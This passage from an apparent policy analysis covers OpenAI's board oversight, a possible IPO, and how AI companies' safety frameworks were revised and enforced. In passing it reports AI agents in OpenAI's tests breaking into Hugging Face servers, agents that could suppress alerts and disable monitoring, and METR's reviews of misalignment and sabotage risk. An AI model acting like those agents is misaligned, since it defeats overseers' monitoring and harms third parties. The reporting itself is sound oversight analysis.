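OpenAI does not appear to have answered the review point by point. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had already given part of an answer when he testified in Musk's case. Explaining why the nonprofit has no safety researchers, he described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". It is reasonable to keep the research where the models are, but an overseer needs some people of its own who can judge that research.

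The review also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation appointed one on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline: Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee. Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee, and attends the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The California text calls for a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's version requires only two directors who are not on the PBC's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

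Taylor said that Christiano would strengthen the board's oversight. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The two independent directors, Kolter and Christiano, have much more influence on the committee than on the full board. When OpenAI reorganized the committee in September 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four are still members, Kolter and Christiano need only one of the other three to win a vote. But the Foundation needs the votes of six of its eleven directors to remove a director of the PBC, so at least four of those six would be voting to remove a member of a board on which they also sit.

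Six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026 and run financial companies that buy OpenAI's products.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys software from OpenAI could switch to another supplier, and its chief executive would gain little from a rushed launch. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a more serious conflict. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned shares. A director in that position profits when OpenAI buys more computing power. The California agreement requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide who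 qualifies.

The annual report should help outsiders judge some of this. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review, and the first was due around the end of October. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. The agreement requires OpenAI to show progress toward the mission in the report but does not list what the report must contain, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

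### What a stock market listing would change

Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. The next month, Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* of a possible debut in 2027.

The California agreement does not end the nonprofit's rights when the PBC goes public. Those rights last as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, and public investors could not vote for directors without the nonprofit's approval. The contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right should also continue, but OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders cannot check whether a public listing would trigger any change.

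The nonprofit's protection against the removal of directors would weaken somewhat as OpenAI sells new shares, because each sale reduces the nonprofit's stake in the company. Not For Private Gain estimates that the nonprofit's 26% stake may already have fallen to about 22%. If it fell to 15%, other stockholders would need about 78% of the remaining votes to remove a director, instead of 90%. They would also be harder to organize, because there would be many more of them.

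The larger danger is that the nonprofit gives up some of its rights voluntarily. Banks and investors may argue that OpenAI's shares would sell for more if stockholders could elect some of the directors. A 10% higher price would add about $20 billion to the nonprofit's stake of roughly $200 billion, and its directors could persuade themselves that the money would do more good than the votes. Nine of the eleven directors who would make that decision also serve the company selling the shares.

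They would have to give the attorneys general notice first. California would get three weeks, which would be a good time to demand something in return, such as a published contract for the committee or a majority of directors who serve only the nonprofit. The state won its first concessions in 2025 because OpenAI needed its approval to raise money, and a company about to go public has just as much reason to avoid a court fight.

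## What have AI companies publicly promised, and have they kept it?

AI companies have published many safety promises since 2018, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others. A promise to spend a fixed share of computing power on safety is as precise as a deadline for publishing a report, but only the company has the figures needed to check it. The table gives examples of the main kinds of promise.

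| Kind of pledge | Example | What an outsider would need to see | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional promise | OpenAI Charter, 2018: stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and help it | Whether a rival qualifies, though OpenAI named no judge | OpenAI has not invoked it, and its 2026 principles omit it |
| Numerical promise | OpenAI, 2023: 20% of its computing power for alignment research | How OpenAI divides its chips among teams | OpenAI reportedly fell far short |
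| Joint list | White House, 2023, and Seoul, 2024 | Published tests, policies and frameworks | Mixed, and best where the list set a deadline |
| Safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023 | Test results, safeguards and release decisions | Anthropic followed some rules and rewrote others |

### The 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

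OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for alignment research was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the promise amounted to 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If OpenAI was using 500 units a year by 2026, the promised share would be 1% of that year's use.

OpenAI seems to have fallen short even of that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and complained publicly that the team had struggled for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it.

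The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that other safety teams have used the promised share. It appears to have published no figures that would show whether they have. The public learned of the shortfall only because people who had seen the allocations talked to a reporter.

### The White House and Seoul lists

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to test their models before release, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Most of the commitments had no deadline or measure of success.

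The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies, including xAI, signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

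The deadline worked fairly well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in the spring of 2025. xAI released only a draft in time for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published it in August.

The Seoul promises that had no deadline led to disputes. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, and published the safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments. Neither side could prove its case because the Seoul list set no deadline for publication.

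### How Anthropic's framework changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) and set safeguards for each. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

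Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise, describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That May, Anthropic acted on this commitment by releasing its new model, Claude Opus 4, with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons.

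But Anthropic had been changing other parts of the policy all along. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) logs every revision, and the table lists the most important ones.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allowed six months of model improvements between full assessments, up from three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
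| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current one | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the promise to pause whatever rivals do | Regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
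| 3.4, July 2026 | Gave fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | A duty to disclose each redaction |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and several are convincing. For example, it found that testing every three months took time its teams could have spent improving their methods. It justified the insider exemption by arguing that biological misuse would mostly come from many users getting around a model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard.

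Only a few people have to agree to a revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give outsiders advance notice. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on February 24, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect the same day. At the time, the trust had not yet filled all four of its board seats.

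### What is left of the promise to pause

Anthropic explains the 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but wants to be ready for it.

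The policy now has two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other lists what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Previous versions had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and in 2026 that exception became the general approach.

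An appendix preserves a promise to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which are models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
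- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, and two rivals are three months behind, one with excellent precautions and one with almost none. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic's lead is too small, and the second does not apply because one rival is careless. Anthropic may then go ahead, although the 2023 policy would have required it to stop unless its safeguards were ready. One reckless company near the frontier is enough to suspend both promises, and a pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation.

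Anthropic can still choose to pause. In April, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it did not promise to do so.

As a procedural check, the new policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models would be dangerous anyway. On paper, this gives the trustees a more direct say over a dangerous model than any power they are known to have under the charter. But Anthropic decides whether the argument plays a "major role", and the board needs only to consult the trustees before deleting the rule.

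### The threshold that Anthropic has met

The threshold for automating AI research matters more than the others because the promises to delay take effect once it is reached. That happens if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. Progress multiplies, so if models normally improve by a factor $b$ in a year and actually improve by a factor $a$, the acceleration is

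$$r=\frac{\ln a}{\ln b},$$

and the pace has doubled when $r = 2$. In Anthropic's own example, normal progress is 9-fold a year, so doubling means 81-fold, not 18-fold. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again on July 8. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. For its August Risk Report, Anthropic assessed its models as of July 15, a week after the second revision, and concluded that the acceleration was below 2.

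METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report. In the 9-fold example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

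On November 10, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". It disclosed this in an amendment to its prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Even with the threshold met, the policy did not require Anthropic to stop. It calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended, and outside review of the Risk Reports. Anthropic still listed the July version as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

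Anthropic has met one of the related goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal system at least as good at getting around the company's biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. A specific goal with a date is a good model for other pledges, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

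Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework by January 15, 2027, on how fast AI research should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The plan is consistent with the rewrite, in which Anthropic asks for rules that would slow all developers instead of promising to slow down alone.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated each model's risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, after taking safeguards into account. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

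In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this with a simpler system of two levels. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of dangers and said its other policies would cover it. More than a year later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion as one of the framework's risk areas, which suggests that outsiders can easily miss a revision.

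In the most controversial addition, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

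These conditions make the clause better than a simple exemption, especially the duty to announce its use, but OpenAI would apply all of them itself. Its reasoning is similar to Anthropic's, which is that holding back achieves less once somebody else has released something equally dangerous. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

In 2025, OpenAI's leaders could make these changes without outside consent, and OpenAI published them without a notice period. Since the restructuring, such changes may also need the Safety and Security Committee's approval, depending on the wording of its unpublished contract.

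In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework has legal force, but Not For Private Gain found it weaker in several ways than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can change. For example, OpenAI had committed to working with third parties on its tests, but the new framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". It also mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face that July were running in OpenAI's own tests.

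### When Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI's 2025 framework left out the safeguards for Critical models. The company promised to add them before any of its models reached that level, and to review the whole framework at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the framework in 17 months.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to decide what safeguards such a model needed when it might already have one.

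OpenAI responded with substantial measures, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and required stronger isolation for its tests. It estimated that a new system for monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the work if that system raises a top-priority alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

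OpenAI had restarted the large run by the time it released the model on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level, and OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI only partly kept its promises. It slowed down, which is among the clearest public examples of a safety framework affecting a company's work, although it might have paused some training even without a framework because the Hugging Face attack had just shown that its tests were insecure. But the framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI also failed to write the safeguards in advance, which was meant to stop it from improvising them when a valuable model was waiting for release.

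In April 2025, OpenAI could have required strict isolation and constant monitoring for any Critical model and added the details later. It could fairly reply that nobody knew then exactly what a model like Astra would need, but that is a better reason for leaving the list of safeguards incomplete than for leaving it empty. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

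### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The February version added recommended levels of security against theft and a section on models that deceive their developers. The September version added harmful manipulation and covered models used inside the company in more detail.

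Google gave broadly the same reason for each revision, which was that research and discussions with outside experts had improved its understanding of the risks. It can change the framework without outside approval, and it published the new versions without a period for objections. In 2025, it also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

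Meta's first framework, published in February 2025 just before the Paris summit, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing any model it rated critical. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a careless rival has already released a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model no longer meets that definition, and its rating can fall without any change to the framework.

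All four companies have made at least some of their promises depend on their rivals' behaviour. Anthropic specifies when it will still delay, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its promises, Google attaches a general warning, and Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with rivals.

### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the eight 2023 commitments. It used a detailed rubric and awarded points for behaviour that the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half.

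Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. A company could score zero because its security is poor, or because it has good security but doesn't describe it for fear of helping thieves.

Reviews of the frameworks that companies published after Seoul have a similar limitation, because they assess the written rules and not whether companies follow them. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and even a company that copied the best feature of every framework would have reached only about 52%.

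The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a broader scope. For its Winter 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI and Meta received a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over very advanced AI.

Some of the index's indicators come closer to measuring conduct, such as how models perform on safety tests that outsiders can run. But much of the index relies on information that is already public. For example, the Future of Life Institute cites corporate announcements, news reports and filings in its notes on company structure. The index therefore rightly rewards openness, but readers could not have learned from it about the weak isolation in OpenAI's tests before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

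Anthropic's outside audit of its policy has a similar gap. About once a year, the company hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The audit does not cover "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass by publishing every report on time, even if its safeguards worked badly.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders need access to private information to know how a company behaves, and METR has had more than most. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own reports.

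METR's verdicts have become more guarded. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models sabotaging human work was very low. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, which METR covered in an updated review. The outside review was useful because the weak argument would otherwise have stood.

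In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

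Limited capability is a worrying basis for a "low" rating, because it is the one protection that Anthropic is working to remove. If the next models are much stronger and the safeguards are no better, the same reasoning would no longer support that rating.

METR's review was fairly limited because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not include an inspection of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Some examples in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who relied on the published report probably had too favourable an impression of it.

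METR got much better access for its work on the pace of research, but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable concern about safety as well as profit, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for some of its conclusions.

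Anthropic's reports contain information that embarrasses the company. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. No scorecard based on public documents could have found these problems before Anthropic disclosed them. The classifier gap also shows that a company can unknowingly fail to maintain a promised safeguard for almost a year.

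### Broken promises or better rules?

Critics argue that companies weaken their safety pledges as soon as keeping them would hurt their business. During an intense race, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and cited its competitors as the reason. OpenAI added its clause on rivals the day before it released a major new model, o3. Anthropic added the insider exemption days before it needed it. A company can amend its framework with a board vote or less, so it rarely has to break a rule openly.

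The companies reply that they wrote the first frameworks when nobody knew how to test for these dangers, and that keeping a bad rule does not make anyone safer. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later concluded that those abilities did not justify the safeguards. Following the rule would have taken staff time that could have gone to more serious risks.

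Each account is right about some of the changes. Replacing a poor test with a better one is ordinary learning, and Anthropic's regular Risk Reports have given outsiders more to examine. Ending the promise to pause is different, because Anthropic had not learned that a pause would fail to make its own models safer. It decided that pausing alone would have too many drawbacks and achieve too little, even though rivals were already racing when it made the promise in 2023.

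GovAI sees merit in the new version's honesty, since a promise that a company would not keep can give the public false confidence. It also warns that rivals may treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments. Conditional promises could in principle have the opposite effect, with each company staying careful because the others do. But that requires each company to know how careful the others are, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

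The timing of a revision offers some evidence about motive. Revising a rule just before it would bind deserves more suspicion than revising it long before, which probably reflects learning. Anthropic narrowed its research threshold in July 2026, when it was already close to meeting it. Yet four months later, before it had to, Anthropic declared the narrower threshold met on the basis of forecasts, which a company that only wanted to avoid that declaration would not do.

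A company could remove much of the suspicion by promising that any weaker version of its framework will take effect only after 90 days. If Anthropic had done this, its promise to pause would have remained in force until May 25, 2026, and employees, customers and officials would have had three months to object. The delay would also have prevented the company from changing a rule in the same week it wanted to release a model the rule forbade. Emergency changes that tighten the rules could still take effect at once.

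## When can someone outside the company enforce a public pledge?

When a company breaks its own pledge, usually only its staff, its customers and the press can hold it accountable. But since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks. Regulators and investors can also sue over false statements about safety. In the autumn of 2026, several developers agreed to let outsiders check their work.

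### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

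The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises, said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and not violate it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. An analysis for the California Legislature puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Lawmakers had cut it from $10 million while they negotiated the bill. In the earlier example, a developer could gain $500 million by skipping tests and had an even chance of getting caught. To outweigh that gain, the state would have to prove

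$$\frac{\$500\text{ million}}{0.5\times\$1\text{ million}}=1{,}000\text{ violations}.$$

A court might count one launch as several violations, but it would be very unlikely to count a thousand. An official finding against the company would probably hurt it more than the penalties would, by damaging its reputation and giving evidence to other people with claims against it.

SB 53 also does little to stop a company from rewriting its framework. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently weaken a rule and release a model under the weaker rule weeks before disclosing the change.

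The whistleblower rules may matter more than the fine. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the developer may not stop them or punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their lawyers' fees. The researchers who knew that OpenAI was withholding chips from its Superalignment team could have used such rules, at least if the promise had been part of a framework. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, and it also excludes many engineers who might notice a problem but do not work on risk.

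Under SB 53, developers report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public cannot demand to see the reports. Lawmakers also narrowed several categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it may not have qualified, even though the agents broke into another company's servers. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but since the attack the company's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53.

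### New York, the European Union and Washington

New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice also build on frameworks that the companies write themselves.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |
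| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission, with power to fine from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is the only one large enough to change the result of the calculation above. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty of 3% is $1.5 billion. A 50% chance of paying that has an expected cost of $750 million, more than the $500 million gain. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, which refused to, can try to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

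Federal action could undo the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override such laws and did not propose a federal requirement to have a safety framework. By June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had drafted a federal bill, the Great American AI Act.

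That month, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a different approach, a national framework that builds on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes this as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill. Congress does not appear to have overridden the state laws as of early December 2026, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still applies.

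### Laws against deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their choices, but it doesn't have to prove intent. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, now Meta, settled charges about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

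An AI company's safety claims could become enforceable in the same two steps, but only if the FTC chooses to act, because private citizens cannot sue under its statute. In October 2026, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case.

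California makes a similar argument under state law in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of "constant oversight" during its tests. A court can check that assurance against the company's logs.

Boone reports that Attorney General Bonta's suit also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state has good reason to use this evidence. But if every honest report is used in court against the company that published it, companies' lawyers will advise them to publish fewer, unless courts and regulators give some credit for disclosure.

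Securities law lets people who bought shares in Anthropic's November offering sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration statement without proving that it intended to deceive them. For most later statements, investors have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. This liability may explain why Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automating AI research.

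Investors who sue recover their own losses, not those of people a model harms. If a false safety claim never affects the share price, investors have little to sue over, even if the model was very dangerous.

### Why vague promises escape

A promise is about the future, so it generally counts as a false statement only if the company never meant to keep it. Courts also dismiss general boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer or investor would rely on. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders who had relied on the company's code of ethics, which its chief executive had broken. The court treated the code as a set of aspirations. A court would probably treat "We put safety first" the same way, but "we tested this model for biological risks before release" is a statement of fact that can be false.

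Securities law protects companies from liability for many predictions that come with meaningful warnings, although the statutory protection does not cover initial public offerings. A safety framework full of "may", "where appropriate" and "we expect to" also gives investors and regulators few claims they could prove false.

A case that Gallagher describes shows how much a numerical limit helps outsiders check a pledge. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model whose rate was 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but outsiders could see almost at once that the model exceeded the limit.

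Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released an updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had run further tests. The increase looks material, but Google could dispute what "material" means because the promise didn't include a number.

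### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also agree to let outsiders look for breaches. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR now had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This is an improvement, because Anthropic could have entirely blocked METR's earlier review of its risk report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

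OpenAI made agreements with four embedded assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay of a few weeks could be harmless for a study of last year's models, but it could make a warning about a new model useless if OpenAI plans to release that model within days.

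Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power. Bank examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot dismiss them. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, so Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement or decline to renew it. No published account of either company's agreements describes an evaluator with the power to stop a release.

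In the inequality, embedded evaluators raise $p$, the chance that someone detects a breach, but leave the penalty to others. They could be very useful to an attorney general, or to directors checking whether managers are telling them everything. Dismissing METR after a critical report would look terrible, which gives its staff some protection. That protection would be stronger if the company had promised in advance to announce any dismissal and let the evaluator publish a response. Listed American companies must already disclose a change of financial auditor within four business days and report any serious disagreements with the auditor.

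### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball calls it a "self-regulatory safety framework".

In December, the White House set deadlines for the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would presumably apply them.

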